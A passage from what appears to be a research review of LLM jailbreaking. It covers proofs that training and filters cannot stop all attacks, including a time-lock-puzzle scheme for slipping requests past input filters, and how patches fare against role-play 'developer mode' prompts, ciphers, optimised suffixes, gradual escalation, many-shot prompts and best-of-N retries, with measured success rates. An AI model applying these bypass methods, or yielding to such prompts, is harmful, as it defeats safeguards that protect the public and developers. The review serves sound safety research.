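Su and colleagues also propose a change to reward-based training, which normally penalises a model for moving away from its earlier behaviour. For harmful requests only, they base the penalty on how the earlier model would answer if a reminder to follow ethical standards came before the request. They trained an open model this way and tested it with plain requests and ten kinds of attack. The average attack success rate fell from 42.0% to 37.0% on one set of harmful requests and from 28.4% to 20.9% on another. The model's score on a test of general helpfulness fell from 6.8 to 6.6. The strongest attack still worked on just over half the requests in each set.

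A paper that calls jailbreaks unavoidable also shows that a different training objective can prevent an eighth to a quarter of them. These findings are compatible because training can make jailbreaks rarer without preventing them all.

### Limits on filtering

If training can't guarantee safety, a developer might leave the model as it is and screen its inputs and outputs. Ball, Gluch and colleagues (2025), in *On the Impossibility of Separating Intelligence from Judgment*, use cryptography to prove that this can't always work either. Their main theorem concerns input filters that run much faster than the model. It relies on a time-lock puzzle, a kind of puzzle that anyone can solve, but only after a set amount of computing that extra machines cannot shorten. The argument goes as follows:

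1. An attacker creates a puzzle, which gives them a shortcut to its solution, and uses the solution to encrypt a harmful request.
2. The attacker hides the puzzle and the encrypted request in the random word choices of an innocent-looking text. Both look like random digits, so the text has the same statistics as any other.
3. The filter does not have time to solve the puzzle, so it cannot distinguish the text from a truly innocent one.
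4. The model recovers the digits, solves the puzzle, decrypts the request and carries it out.

The proof requires a model that performs the fourth step, and ordinary language models don't. Ball and colleagues construct one and admit that its behaviour is contrived. They have therefore proved that some possible models defeat every fast input filter, which is much weaker than proving that ChatGPT or Claude does. But they point out that theoretical weaknesses in cryptography have often led to real attacks. In 2016, for example, thieves used a seemingly contrived flaw in Ethereum smart contracts to steal more than $60 million. The encoded jailbreak that government testers used against Anthropic's safeguards also relied on a model that could read something its filters missed, though it didn't need a time-lock puzzle.

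The main theorem does not apply to a filter with as much computing power as the model. Ball and colleagues reply that such a filter would be expensive and that developers would have to make the filter itself safe. They also prove that even a more powerful filter fails if the model and the attacker share a secret key, but this result assumes a model built to cooperate with attackers.

For output filters, they prove that a model can produce harmful answers that no efficient filter can distinguish from safe ones, even if the filter runs for longer than the model. This applies only when harm is hard to recognise from the answer. Their example is a complex business plan that cuts costs by subtly excluding certain clients. They acknowledge that filtering is trivial when harm is easy to recognise, so the theorem does not rule out blocking a bomb recipe in plain English.

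Ball and colleagues conclude that a safe system needs judgement inside the model, but Wolf and colleagues' theorem implies that an attacker can overcome that judgement. Neither result rules out a combination of training and filters that makes attacks require more resources than they are worth.

### Judging a jailbreak by its price

In these proofs, a model "can be jailbroken" if a suitable prompt exists. In the same sense, anyone can open an encrypted file, because the right key exists and could be found by trying every possibility. Nobody regards that as a flaw in the encryption, since a 128-bit key has about 3.4 × 10³⁸ possible values. Wolf and colleagues' formula gives the length of the prompt, which is like the length of the key, but not how much work it takes to find the prompt.

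Finding a jailbreak is easier than guessing a key for at least two reasons. First, an attacker learns nothing from a nearly correct key, but can learn from a partly compliant answer which change to the prompt helped. Second, many different prompts work. Wolf and colleagues prove that, if the evidence doesn't vary too much between texts, most sufficiently long texts drawn from the harmful component will work as jailbreaks. However, attackers don't have access to that component, and none of the proofs sets an upper limit on how difficult developers could make the search.

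The practical version of this view is to assume that every model has jailbreaks and to judge each one by what it costs and what it unlocks. A simple formula for the cost of each useful answer is

cost per answer = F/m + c/q

where F is the cost of finding the jailbreak, m is the number of useful answers it provides before it stops working, c is the cost of one attempt and q is the chance that an attempt succeeds. Suppose the search costs $5,000, each attempt costs five cents and one attempt in 20 succeeds. A narrow jailbreak that provides a single answer costs $5,001. A universal jailbreak that provides 1,000 answers costs $6 for each, and if a patch stops it after ten answers, the cost rises to $501. These figures are invented, and measured prices vary widely, but the formula shows where different safeguards act. Training can raise F and lower q, while fast patching lowers m.

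A jailbreak's value depends on what the attacker could get elsewhere. An attacker has no reason to pay six dollars for an answer that a search engine gives for free, but $5,001 would be cheap for the missing step in a biological weapon. Safeguards that stop a bored teenager may therefore do little against a government or a well-funded criminal group.

If every jailbreak comes from a permanent weakness, calling one structural doesn't distinguish it from the rest. It is more useful to distinguish fixes that double the effort an attack takes from fixes that multiply it by a million. Measuring effort also makes the view easier to test. Otherwise it is almost impossible to refute, because its supporters can always say that a model which withstood every attack would have fallen to more effort. Researchers can measure whether the success rate levels off well below 100% as attackers' effort increases,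 which would be evidence against the view.

### Removing the capability

The proofs don't apply to a model that lacks the harmful behaviour or knowledge entirely. Wolf and colleagues' theorem covers an undesired behaviour that training has made less likely but not removed, and Su and colleagues assume that the model can still produce harmful answers it learned in pretraining. If a model never learned how to make a nerve agent, a jailbreak may make it willing to help, but its instructions will be wrong.

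Moonshot, an AI company in Beijing, tried a limited version of this with Kimi K3.1 Pro, which it announced in October 2026. Moonshot intended to release the weights, so it could not rely on later patches. According to *Moonshot Curbs Hacking Ability In New Kimi Model* (2026), the company removed cyber-related data from the training text and the reinforcement-learning tasks, while keeping the model's general coding skills.

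The cuts had a modest effect on hacking ability. *Moonshot releases Kimi K3.1 Pro and says it cut its hacking skills* (Constantin, 2026) reports results from the company's own test of exploiting real software flaws. The previous model, Kimi K3, solved 33.3% of the tasks, a version of the new model trained without the cuts solved 90.5%, and the released version solved 81%. The cuts doubled the failure rate, from 9.5% to 19%, but about five-sixths of the improvement over K3 remained without the hacking material. This is probably because exploiting a flaw takes much the same skills as fixing one, such as reading unfamiliar code, finding the mistake and testing a guess about it.

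The experiment was also a weak test of removing hacking material from training. Maier (2026) notes in *Kimi K3.1 Pro* that the new model has the same base as K3 and differs mainly in its later training. If so, it still had whatever K3 had learned about hacking in pretraining, and Moonshot had mostly avoided teaching it more. A model trained from the beginning without hacking material might have scored much lower.

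Moonshot said it aimed only to avoid releasing weights that would "extend the absolute frontier of cyber capability", not to remove the capability entirely. Constantin also reports that Moonshot scored V4.1-Flash, a rival open model from DeepSeek, at 85.7%. The uncut Kimi would have beaten that score, but the released version did not. Kimi K3.1 Pro therefore added little on this test for an attacker who could already download DeepSeek's model. That reasoning is sound for a single release, but it would allow every company to go as far as its most permissive competitor.

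Capability matters most when refusals are weak, as they were in Kimi K3. In an assessment published by the US standards agency NIST, British and American government testers found that K3's safeguards did not stop it from attempting to develop exploits or carry out offensive operations. An attacker therefore did not need a jailbreak, and the main limit was K3's own lack of skill. In a simulated attack on a company network, K3 completed an average of 17 of the 32 steps, compared with 28.5 for the most capable American models. K3.1 Pro scored much higher on Moonshot's test, which suggests that this limit is now weaker.

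Removing a capability also hinders legitimate work. Moonshot argues that open models help organisations inspect and secure their own software, including old systems that get little attention, and a model that is worse at finding flaws is less useful for this. The loss resembles over-refusal, except that users cannot recover the ability by explaining that their purpose is legitimate. A determined attacker may be able to recover it by training the open weights on hacking material or by putting the missing facts in the prompt.

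Removal should work better for knowledge with few other uses, such as the recipe for a particular nerve agent, than for a skill like hacking, which a model can build from ordinary programming knowledge. For such skills, developers would have to keep removing material as general ability grows, and each new model could still be more dangerous than the last.

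## Whether a patch for one jailbreak stops the next variant

An old jailbreak may work on a new model because the developer never patched it, because an attacker found a variant that gets around the patch, or because a later release undid a patch that had worked. Only a variant that gets around a patch is evidence against the training method, though people often describe all three cases as failed patches. An unpatched jailbreak is a sign of neglect, and a patch undone by a later release is a sign of poor testing, much like the WebKit vulnerability that developers fixed and later reopened.

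Four families of jailbreaks have been known long enough to apply the variant test, which checks whether a fix for an attack also works on versions that weren't used to develop the fix.

### Role-play prompts

By early 2023, a few months after ChatGPT's release, people were posting role-play prompts on a website called JailbreakChat and voting for the ones that worked. According to *JailbreaksOverTime*, the most popular entry on 9 June 2023 told ChatGPT to act as a version of itself in developer mode, and ended with a blank for the user's request. *A Comprehensive Security Analysis of Jailbreak Resilience in GPT and DeepSeek Models* (Wu, Li and colleagues, 2025) cites a larger collection of 15,140 prompts, in which researchers found 1,405 jailbreaks.

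Developers responded by training models to refuse such prompts. Anthropic had apparently done this by the time of Claude v1.3, which resisted every role-play attack in Wei and colleagues' 2023 tests. In *aiXamine*, Deniz, Boshmaf and colleagues (2026) ran three older sets of attacks on several generations of models. The first set relies on role-play and manipulative instructions, and the second on ciphers. In the third, called PAIR, another language model keeps rewriting the prompt in response to the target's answers. The table gives the share of attacks that succeeded.

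| Model | Role-play and manipulative instructions | Ciphers | Rewritten prompts (PAIR) |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 16% | 35% | 95% |
| GPT-5 | 1.2% | 3.2% | 25% |
| Claude 3.5 | 0.9% | 28% | 59% |
| Claude 4.5 | 0.5% | 0.1% | 4% |
| Grok 3 | 32% | 26% | 100% |
| Grok 4 | 3.2% | 0.3% | 77% |
| Grok 4.1 | 0.9% | 2.9% | 62% |
| Gemini 3 | 5.1% | 3.9% | 80% |

The old role-play prompts have almost stopped working on these companies' newer models, but custom rewritten prompts still succeed most of the time on Grok 4.1 and Gemini 3.

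Part of this gap comes from the number of attempts. A fixed prompt gets one try, while PAIR may use nearly 20. If a single try works 1.2% of the time, as the first set did on GPT-5, then 20 independent tries would succeed about 21% of the time, close to PAIR's 25%. The same calculation for Grok 4.1 gives 17%, but the actual rate was 62%. On this rough estimate, repeated attempts alone could explain most of PAIR's success on GPT-5 but not on Grok 4.1.

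Deniz and colleagues also ran four tests of harmless requests. The average acceptance rate rose from 67% for Claude 3.5 to 82% for Claude 4.5, so Claude's improvement did not come simply from refusing more. However, Claude 4.5 did worse than Claude 3.5 on two of the four tests. GPT-5 accepted 88% of harmless requests, down from 94% for GPT-4o.

Role-play remains the most successful category in some tests. Maple and colleagues report an average unsafe-response rate of 35.7% for role-play and template prompts across their eight open models. That figure is hard to interpret because the automated grader wrongly flagged 37.9% of safe answers as unsafe on a human-labelled sample. If it had made that mistake as often in the main test, every category would have scored at least 37.9%, but all of them scored lower. The grader must have made it less often in the main test, but how much less is unknown.

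### Encodings and rare languages

Wei and colleagues showed in 2023 that GPT-4 would answer some harmful requests written in Base64, and other researchers got similar results with ciphers and rare languages. The ciphers in Deniz and colleagues' tests now rarely work on the leading closed models, but it isn't clear why. The developers may have added encoded requests to the training data, or taught the models to reason about safety rules, as OpenAI did with o1. They may also have improved their filters, which were switched on during the tests.

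Attackers moved on to codes that no training set could contain, such as the invented ones that Huang, Li and Tang taught models in the prompt. Government testers later built a universal jailbreak based on an encoding, which led Anthropic to restructure its safeguards.

Some recent attacks disguise a request by changing its structure instead of its spelling. In Maple and colleagues' tests, prompts that put the request inside a wrapper or data format produced unsafe answers 32.8% of the time. Encodings and unusual characters were among the categories with rates between 12.0% and 14.9%. *Jailbreak Foundry* (2026), which reproduced published attacks, reports a similar gap for GPT-5.1, with success rates of 65.2% for formal formats and 26.0% for obfuscated text.

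Whether a structured format counts as a variant of a cipher depends on how broadly one defines the family. A patch may stop nearly all ciphers but do little about disguised requests in general. Low success rates for encoded prompts can also be misleading because, as Maple and colleagues point out, a model may be unable to read them.

Evidence on rare-language jailbreaks is more limited, because the experiment by Nguyen, Menon and colleagues covered only three small models. The clearest variant is the mix of Japanese and English that Williams-King and colleagues used on GPT-4o.

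### Optimised suffixes

Shida and colleagues trace optimised suffixes to a July 2023 paper by Zou and others. Finding these suffixes requires access to a model's weights, but suffixes found on open models also worked on closed ones. They soon became less effective on closed models, and in the past-tense study, suffixes found on another model hardly ever worked on GPT-4o.

Evidence on current models is weak. Ubicloud, a cloud company, reported on its blog that Claude Opus 4.8 and Kimi K2.6 resisted every attack in a combined test of suffixes and PAIR prompts, while DeepSeek-V4-Pro resisted 93.5%. The combined score doesn't show how well the suffixes worked on their own.

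A suffix transferred from one model to another is a fixed text, so its failure is weak evidence that a new search aimed at the second model would also fail. Wu and colleagues list many improved searches, including some that are faster and some that produce readable suffixes. Most of these searches need the model's weights or output probabilities, which a company can keep private. Closed models may therefore resist attack partly because this information is secret, a protection that open models lack.

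An attacker without the weights can still search for jailbreaks by watching how the model responds. In *Jailbreak Foundry*'s results, attacks guided by the target's responses succeeded 71.5% of the time on GPT-4 but only 26.8% on GPT-5.1. The success rate of attacks that generated independent variants without feedback rose from 45.0% to 50.9%. The paper's explanation is that feedback helps only when refusals reveal something useful. If so, GPT-5.1 is harder than GPT-4 to probe step by step, but no harder to jailbreak with a varied batch of prompts.

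In *AI Security Leaderboard*, Timm, Struppek and colleagues (2026) ran a large test of leading models but left out searches against the target because these cost too much to run at that scale. They note that such searches can be particularly effective on the best-defended models, where fixed attacks tend to stop making progress.

### Gradual escalation

Russinovich, Salem and Eldan described gradual escalation in April 2024, and according to Shida and colleagues, it succeeded more than 70% of the time. Each message looks harmless on its own, so a defence that checks one message at a time has little to detect. The natural fix is for filters to take the conversation's history into account, as Timm and colleagues recommend.

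Later versions automated the conversation. Some use a team of models to plan and adjust the attack, and Wu and colleagues describe one based on deceptive stories that succeeded almost every time against reasoning models such as DeepSeek-R1. Among defenses, the Rapid Response classifier learned to block gradual escalation, but it was a research system.

It is hard to say how well current models resist gradual escalation, because Maple and colleagues tested only single messages, and Timm and colleagues used follow-up messages written in advance, which can't adapt to the model's answers. Shida and colleagues tested a related attack on gpt-oss-20b, an open OpenAI model. They inserted harmful tool calls into the middle of legitimate tasks and report a "vulnerability rate" of 98.8%. They think the model kept treating the context as safe because it had been innocent so far, and gradual escalation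 seems to work the same way. No earlier measurement exists for comparison, so the result can't show whether a fix failed.

The table below summarizes the four families, with rare languages in a separate row. The figures for old role-play prompts, rewritten prompts and ciphers are ranges across GPT-5, Claude 4.5, Grok 4.1 and Gemini 3.

| Family | First reported | Fix | Next variant | Success on models of 2025–2026 | Outcome |
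|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Role-play | Late 2022 | Refusal training on role-play | Prompts rewritten for each target | Old prompts 0.5–5.1%, rewritten prompts 4–80% | Patched, then bypassed on several models |
| Encodings | 2023 | Unclear, perhaps training and filters | Invented codes, structured formats | Ciphers 0.1–3.9%, formal formats 65.2% on GPT-5.1 | Old ciphers patched, then bypassed by other disguises |
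| Rare languages | 2023 | Unclear | Mixed languages | 2.7% on small open models, by a strict grader | Unclear |
| Optimised suffixes | July 2023 | Unclear | Readable suffixes, searches without the weights | 0–6.5% in a test that also included PAIR | Old suffixes mostly blocked, fresh searches little tested |
| Gradual escalation | April 2024 | Filters that read the whole conversation | Automated conversations | No comparable figures | Unclear |

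### How quickly jailbreaks change

A patch that covers close variants is more useful if attackers change their methods slowly. *JailbreaksOverTime* tests this with 3,900 jailbreaks and 19,650 harmless prompts from February to December 2023. The researchers trained a safety classifier, which reads only the user's prompt, on the first month of data and did not update it. Over the next nine months, the share of jailbreaks it missed rose from 0.2% to 5.5%.

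Even at the end, the old detector still caught more than 94% of jailbreaks, most of which it had never seen. That is a good result on the variant test, but it is less reassuring against a persistent attacker. Someone who tries one jailbreak after another has an even chance of getting through within 347 attempts if the detector misses 0.2% of jailbreaks, and within 13 if it misses 5.5%.

The researchers then retrained the detector every week without any new human labels. It worked as follows:

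1. The current detector labels the week's prompts as jailbreaks or harmless.
2. The researchers add those prompts to the training data and treat the labels as correct.
3. They train a new detector on the enlarged data and use it for the following week.

This kept the miss rate at about 0.3%, with false alarms on 0.1% of harmless prompts. It did as well as retraining with human labels for every prompt.

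Training a detector on its own labels works only if jailbreaks change slowly. Each week, most new jailbreaks were similar enough to earlier ones for the current detector to flag them, and training on them prepared the next detector for prompts that differed slightly more. If jailbreaks changed suddenly, the detector would label the unfamiliar ones harmless, and the next detector would be trained on those errors. Slow change helps patching for the same reason. If next month's attacks are mostly modified versions of this month's, developers can keep up without predicting new kinds of attack.

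The data exclude the attacks most likely to change suddenly, which are optimised suffixes, conversations over several turns and jailbreaks written for a single request. The results also depend on the assumption that attackers did not adapt to the detector. A search program doesn't have to start from last month's popular prompts, and an attacker who knows about the detector has a reason to avoid resembling them. Part of the data is also simulated, with each JailbreakChat prompt appearing in proportion to its votes. The finding therefore applies to people who share and reuse popular prompts, who may well be the majority of users attempting jailbreaks but are probably not the most dangerous.

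Some optimised suffixes got past the retrained detector when the researchers tried them separately. A second method caught some of the attacks the detector missed. This method extracts the suspected jailbreak from a prompt, attaches it to other harmful questions and checks whether a model answers them. At the same 1% false-alarm rate, it missed 4.1% of jailbreaks in the main data, compared with 0.2% for the retrained detector, so the researchers suggest using the second method to alert human analysts to new attacks.

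Weekly updates are realistic for a small detector but much less so for a leading language model. The researchers note that a deployed model's safety training is often months behind the latest jailbreaks. Between releases, the unchanged detector may therefore be a better guide to a model's own refusals than the one updated weekly.

### Combinations of familiar techniques

Attackers don't need a new technique if they can combine old ones. Shida and colleagues tested this on gpt-oss-20b in 2026 with three techniques: presenting the request as a teaching exercise that contrasts good and bad answers, giving the model the role of an expert, and asking it to rate its confidence in its own answer. They wrote ten prompts in each of seven categories, including malware, fraud and biological weapons.

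| Techniques in the prompt | Categories in which the attack succeeded | Reported success rate |
|---|---|---|
| Teaching exercise | 1 of 7 | 14.3% |
| Teaching exercise and expert role | 2 of 7 | 28.6% |
| Expert role and self-rating | 3 of 7 | 42.9% |
| Teaching exercise and self-rating | 5 of 7 | 71.4% |
| All three | 5 of 7 | 71.4% |

The increase from 14.3% to 71.4% is less certain than it looks, because each percentage is the number of successful categories out of seven, not a success rate over 70 independent prompts. If the two versions were equally effective, a gap at least this large in the same direction would still occur about 5% of the time. Shida and colleagues also say that the model resists each of the three techniques individually, but they report individual results only for the teaching exercise. The self-rating alone might have worked almost as well as the combination.

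They argue that several demands at once overload the model's reasoning and leave less of it for safety. They did not test this against the simpler explanation that the model had never seen such combinations in training.

Timm and colleagues provide much better evidence that combinations matter. They collected 67 techniques, mostly from research papers, code repositories and online forums. These can be combined in more than 100 million ways. They chose 1,000 combinations at random, and an experienced tester designed another 500. A combination counted as a universal jailbreak if it worked on at least 75% of 72 harmful requests in one of five domains, such as chemical weapons or hacking.

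Of the random combinations, 63 were universal jailbreaks for Grok 4.5 and 18 for Gemini 3.1 Pro. Of the 500 expert-designed combinations, 385 worked on Grok and 231 on Gemini. The automated graders missed about a quarter of the successful answers in a human-checked sample, so the true numbers may be higher. Neither set produced a universal jailbreak for Claude Fable 5, GPT-5.6 Sol, or the earlier Claude Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.5.

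Timm and colleagues adapted public prompts instead of copying them, because they expected companies to have patched the exact wording of the best-known ones. "What transfers is the underlying mechanism", they write. This is a plausible account of how narrow patches fail, but they did not test the original wordings for comparison, so it is impossible to tell how many of the successes on Grok and Gemini bypassed a patch and how many exploited a weakness the companies had never fixed.

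The results for Claude and GPT are the strongest evidence that a developer can stop many variants at once. None of the 1,000 random trials succeeded, but that is consistent with up to about 0.3% of the possible combinations working, which would be more than 300,000. It is also unclear how much of the resistance comes from safety training. Timm and colleagues attribute it to more than a year of work on layered safeguards, and they tested each model through its company's interface, where a filter could have blocked an answer the model would have given.

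On Grok 4.3, ten of the expert's combinations were universal jailbreaks for biology. On Grok 4.5, none were, but the number in each of the other four domains was similar or higher. The developer had apparently protected biology without dealing with the techniques. The fix stopped every variant in this set for requests about pathogens but made no difference to requests about explosives.

### Jailbreaks that nobody patched

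The clearest case of an unpatched jailbreak is in DeepSeek-V4-Pro, an open Chinese model. In May 2026, Struppek, McIntyre and Pelrine reported in *Security Stress Test* that the model refused every plain harmful request they tried. But a jailbreak posted on social media for its predecessor, DeepSeek-V3.2, worked unchanged on every request and took about 15 minutes of effort. A second prompt, which claimed that the user had special authorisation, took about 45 minutes to develop and worked 99.6% of the time. Forcing the start of the model's answer was equally effective.

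The public jailbreak is a role-play in which the model is in a test mode for developers, much like the most popular prompt on JailbreakChat three years earlier. Developers seem able to fix this kind of role-play, since Claude and GPT now resist most old role-play prompts. There is no sign that DeepSeek tried to fix this one, and Struppek and colleagues say only that its safety updates, "if any", had failed to address it. FAR.AI, the research group behind this test and the leaderboard, similarly reports in *Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard* (2026) that every weakness found in Grok and Gemini belongs to a known class of attack with an existing defence.

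The same DeepSeek model had looked robust in other tests. In Maple and colleagues' benchmark, it was one of the three larger models that gave fewer unsafe answers under attack than to plain requests. In Ubicloud's comparison, it resisted 93.5% of the suffixes and PAIR prompts. These results are compatible because a benchmark averages over many attacks, while an attacker can choose the one that works best. If a model resists 19 out of 20 jailbreaks, the average attack success rate is 5%, but an attacker who has the twentieth can succeed every time.

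DeepSeek's earlier models had a similarly uneven record. Fortune (2025) reported in February that DeepSeek-R1 had failed all 50 common jailbreak prompts in a test by Cisco and the University of Pennsylvania, but the model resisted 83% of the role-play and manipulative prompts in Deniz and colleagues' tests. Wu and colleagues found that DeepSeek models resisted some automated attacks but were more vulnerable to prompts written by hand.

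Even if DeepSeek fixes the jailbreak in its next model or adds a filter to its own service, the jailbreak will keep working on the copies of V4-Pro that people have already downloaded.

### Patches lost in later releases

Showing that a later release undid a patch requires running the same attack on the model before the patch, just after it, and in the later release. Such tests are rare, but Deniz and colleagues' figures for Grok come close. Cipher attacks succeeded 26% of the time on Grok 3, 0.3% on Grok 4 and 2.9% on Grok 4.1. Grok 4.1 kept most of the improvement, but the attacks succeeded about ten times as often as on Grok 4.

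Grok 4.1 was more resistant than Grok 4 to PAIR and to the older role-play prompts, but its score on tests that mostly use plain harmful requests also fell, from 97.0 to 88.0. This change could have come from an attempt to reduce over-refusal, other training that altered the same weights, or a change to the filters, and these scores don't show which.

*Robustness Over Time* (2023), an earlier series of tests, compared successive versions of GPT, Llama and Qwen models on jailbreaks and two other kinds of error, and found that newer versions were no more robust than their predecessors. This doesn't show that newer versions lost earlier patches, since a model that was never patched would give the same result. The more recent tests mostly show old attacks becoming less effective.

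### Gaps in the record

Companies seldom publish enough about a patch for outsiders to apply the variant test. In *State of Jailbreaks*, a talk for FAR.AI, a government tester describes working with OpenAI and Anthropic to find, report and help fix universal jailbreaks in ChatGPT Agent, GPT-5 and Anthropic's safety classifiers. Outsiders could learn from those fixes only if they knew what changed and whether related attacks still worked afterwards. In *AI Jailbreak Disclosure Is Broken. Here's How to Fix It*, Barton-Cooper and Gleave (2026) write that companies can usually fix a jailbreak once they know about it, but that researchers have no safe and reliable way to report one. Some jailbreaks may therefore remain unpatched because nobody told the developer.

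Secrecy is partly justified because a description of a patch can help attackers get round it. Maple and colleagues withhold the exact attacks in their benchmark for this reason, and to stop developers from training specifically for the test. But secrecy also means outsiders cannot check whether a newer model resists a technique or just recognises the published examples of it.

Researchers also seldom rerun old attacks on new models. *JailMeter* (Huang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) did so, reproducing 11 published methods with 60 harmful questions on 12 Llama and GPT models. Success rates generally fell on newer models, which fits the view that developers have patched much of what was published. But some methods also did far worse than their inventors had reported, because the rewritten prompts had drifted from the original questions and the earlier graders had counted any willing answer as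 a success. Comparing an old paper's success rate with a new test's would therefore make the patches look more effective than they were.

In the same rerun, smaller models sometimes resisted complicated attacks because they could not follow the instructions, so a low success rate doesn't always mean a strong defence. Defences tested only on fixed attacks have also tended to look stronger than they are.

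The published record may also understate how well patches work, because new jailbreaks lead to papers or news stories and patches that stop a whole group of variants usually don't. The figures for recurring software vulnerabilities have the same limitation. A company could correct this without publishing any prompts by releasing the success rate of each reported jailbreak before and after the patch, along with the rate for a set of variants it had kept out of training.

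## Whether safety training changes how success grows with an attacker's effort

Some jailbreaks that fail at first begin to work when the attacker makes them longer or repeats them often enough, so an attacker doesn't always need a new variant. The effort test checks whether a fix slows the growth of success with effort or only increases the effort needed before the attack starts to work. Researchers have measured this mainly for prompts filled with examples and for repeated attempts.

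### Many examples in one prompt

*Many-shot Jailbreaking* (Anil, Durmus and colleagues, 2024) studied prompts that put many fake exchanges, in which an assistant complies with requests, before the real request so that the model continues the pattern. On Claude 2.0, an Anthropic model from 2023, the attack failed with five fake exchanges but worked consistently with 256. On a test of malign personality traits, about 128 were enough for the attack to work on all five models tried, including GPT-4.

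The researchers mostly measured the probability of a particular harmful answer, because this changes long before the model actually gives the answer. Averaged over many requests, it followed a power law:

−log P(harmful answer) = C·n^(−α) + floor

Here n is the number of examples, C reflects how unlikely the harmful answer is at the start, and α is the speed at which further examples make it likelier. A floor above zero would limit the attack however long the prompt. (This α is unrelated to the one in Wolf and colleagues' theorem about long prompts.)

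If the floor is zero, an attacker needs n = (C/L)^(1/α) examples to bring −log P down to a target L. If C is 8, α is 0.5 and L is 1 (a probability of 37%), the attacker needs 64 examples. Doubling C raises that to 256, while halving α instead raises it to 4,096. These numbers are illustrative, as are those in the table, which gives the examples needed for several targets.

| Target for −log P | Probability of the answer | C = 8, α = 0.5 | C doubled | α halved |
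|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 2% | 4 | 16 | 16 |
| 2 | 14% | 16 | 64 | 256 |
| 1 | 37% | 64 | 256 | 4,096 |
| 0.5 | 61% | 256 | 1,024 | 65,536 |

Doubling C quadruples the number of examples the attacker needs in every row, so a fix that only raises the starting effort stretches the curve by a constant factor. Halving α squares the number of examples, which multiplies the attacker's work by more when the target success rate is higher.

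Safety training raised C, making the harmful answer less likely without examples, but left α almost unchanged, so each doubling of the examples still helped the attacker about as much as before. Anil and colleagues found this with both supervised fine-tuning and reinforcement learning, first when they trained on general conversations and again when they trained directly against the attack, using prompts of up to ten examples. The curve's floor did not shift noticeably either.

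An attacker can also lower C again. When the researchers added one of Wei and colleagues' competing-objectives attacks to the examples, harmful answers became more likely at every prompt length.

α is hard to change, plausibly because many-shot jailbreaking uses the same circuits as learning harmless tasks from examples in the prompt. Both follow the same kind of curve, and Anthropic's summary for general readers, *Many-shot jailbreaking*, calls the attack a special case of this in-context learning. If they do share circuits, a developer may not be able to lower α for harmful requests without making the model worse at learning from examples in general. Like Spectre, the attack would then exploit a feature that people want to keep.

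Changes to the prompt worked better than training. With 205 examples, the attack succeeded on 61% of requests about deception. Warnings before and after the user's text cut that rate to 2%, while sample refusals placed before the text cut it only to 54%. Anil and colleagues left it to later work to measure how the warnings affect harmless requests.

The sample refusals may have failed because of their position in the prompt. In *Mitigating Many-shot Jailbreak Attacks with One Single Demonstration*, Chen, Zhang and colleagues (2026) added one fixed refusal to attacks with 32 examples on Llama 3.1 8B, a small open model. The attacks' success rate was 58.0% with the refusal at the start, 42.5% in the middle and 4.2% after the user's request. Placed after the request, the refusal kept the rate below 5% on four models at every length from 32 to 256 examples. Without it, the rate at 256 examples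 was 10.7% on Gemini 2.5 Flash and 12.1% on DeepSeek-V3. Over-refusal hardly changed. The tests used four published attacks, none of them designed to cancel the added refusal, so an attacker who knows about it may still be able to raise the success rate by adding examples.

### Training that flattened the curve

Training had a different result in *Mitigating Many-Shot Jailbreaking* (Ackerman and Panickssery, 2025). Ackerman and Panickssery fine-tuned Llama 3.1 8B on about 4,000 examples, a mix of ordinary conversations and many-shot attacks that end with the model behaving properly. In half of the attacks, the fake exchanges had made-up speaker labels, which an attacker would need if a company removed the real labels from users' text.

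After fine-tuning, adding more examples no longer made the harmful answer more likely on three of the four sets of test attacks. With the longest prompts, the original model behaved properly in 3–4% of the tests that tried to get it to insult the user, while the fine-tuned model did so in 97–100%. For harmful questions, the rate of proper behavior rose from 54–79% to at least 96%. The fine-tuned model also refused fewer harmless requests and could still learn a harmless task from examples, but automated judges preferred the original model's replies in long ordinary conversations.

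Ackerman and Panickssery think the made-up labels explain why they flattened the curve when Anil and colleagues could not. They write that the model did not generalise beyond its training set when the training data lacked those labels.

Prompt length might also explain the difference. In their supervised experiment, Anil and colleagues trained on up to ten examples and tested on up to 30, beyond the training range. Ackerman and Panickssery trained on up to 49 harmful questions or 65 insults and tested on at most 48 examples, so their model may have learned to resist prompts of familiar length. They limited prompts to 8,192 tokens, although the model can take longer ones. On the one set of questions where the curve still sloped, they project that jailbreaks would begin at about 256 examples, which would take about four times as many tokens.

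Even so, their experiment is good evidence that a fixed α doesn't prove a structural flaw. They used ordinary supervised fine-tuning aimed at a known attack, which is a patch, and it changed α within the lengths they tested, although Anil and colleagues' training had not.

### Repeated attempts

In *Best-of-N Jailbreaking*, Hughes, Price and colleagues (2024) sent each of 159 harmful requests up to 10,000 times, with random changes such as scrambled letters and odd capitals, until one version worked. They checked by hand the answers that an automated grader had flagged.

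A single plain request to Claude 3.5 Sonnet succeeded 0.6% of the time. With 100 altered attempts the rate was 41%, and with 10,000 it was 78%. GPT-4o reached 89% and Gemini 1.5 Pro 50%. The researchers fitted the results with

−log(attack success rate) = a·N^(−b)

where N is the number of attempts. A curve through the two Claude figures has b ≈ 0.28 and would reach 90% at about 220,000 attempts. Many of the models had a similar b but very different values of a, much as safety training had changed C but not α in the many-shot tests. However, b isn't a property of the model alone. Random changes to the prompt gave a steeper curve than resending it unaltered.

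Attackers can also vary the prompt in more natural ways. In *Jailbreaks as Inference-Time Alignment*, Beetham, Chakraborty and colleagues (2026) used GPT-2, a small model from 2019, to add readable endings to harmful requests. The average success rate on six older models rose from 33% with one attempt to 79% with 100.

The shape of these curves comes largely from differences between requests. If every request had the same chance of succeeding on each attempt, the share still refused would soon fall to almost zero. In practice, easy requests succeed within a few attempts, while hard ones are still refused after many. *Statistical Estimation of Adversarial Risk in Large Language Models under Best-of-N Sampling* (Feng, Liu and colleagues, 2026) assumes that the chances follow a Beta distribution, a flexible family of curves between 0 and 1. After a large number of attempts N, the share still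 refused is then roughly proportional to N^(−s), where s is smaller if more requests have a chance close to zero.

Training that cuts every request's chance of success by the same factor therefore only raises the effort an attacker needs at the start. To make success grow more slowly with effort, training has to cut the chances of the hardest requests by a larger factor than the rest.

Biroli (2026), in *Escaping Alignment*, provides some evidence that training can change how success grows with an attacker's effort. He compared the open model Qwen2.5-7B before and after instruction and safety training. By his fitted figures, a request of average difficulty takes about 40 times as many attempts after training, and a request two standard deviations harder than average takes about 700 times as many.

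Those multiples are rough because Biroli adjusted the strength of the random changes separately for each model and had only one such pair. His main grader was also very lenient. When people checked the answers it had flagged from a smaller Qwen model, they judged only 14% to be harmful.

### Longer reasoning and larger models

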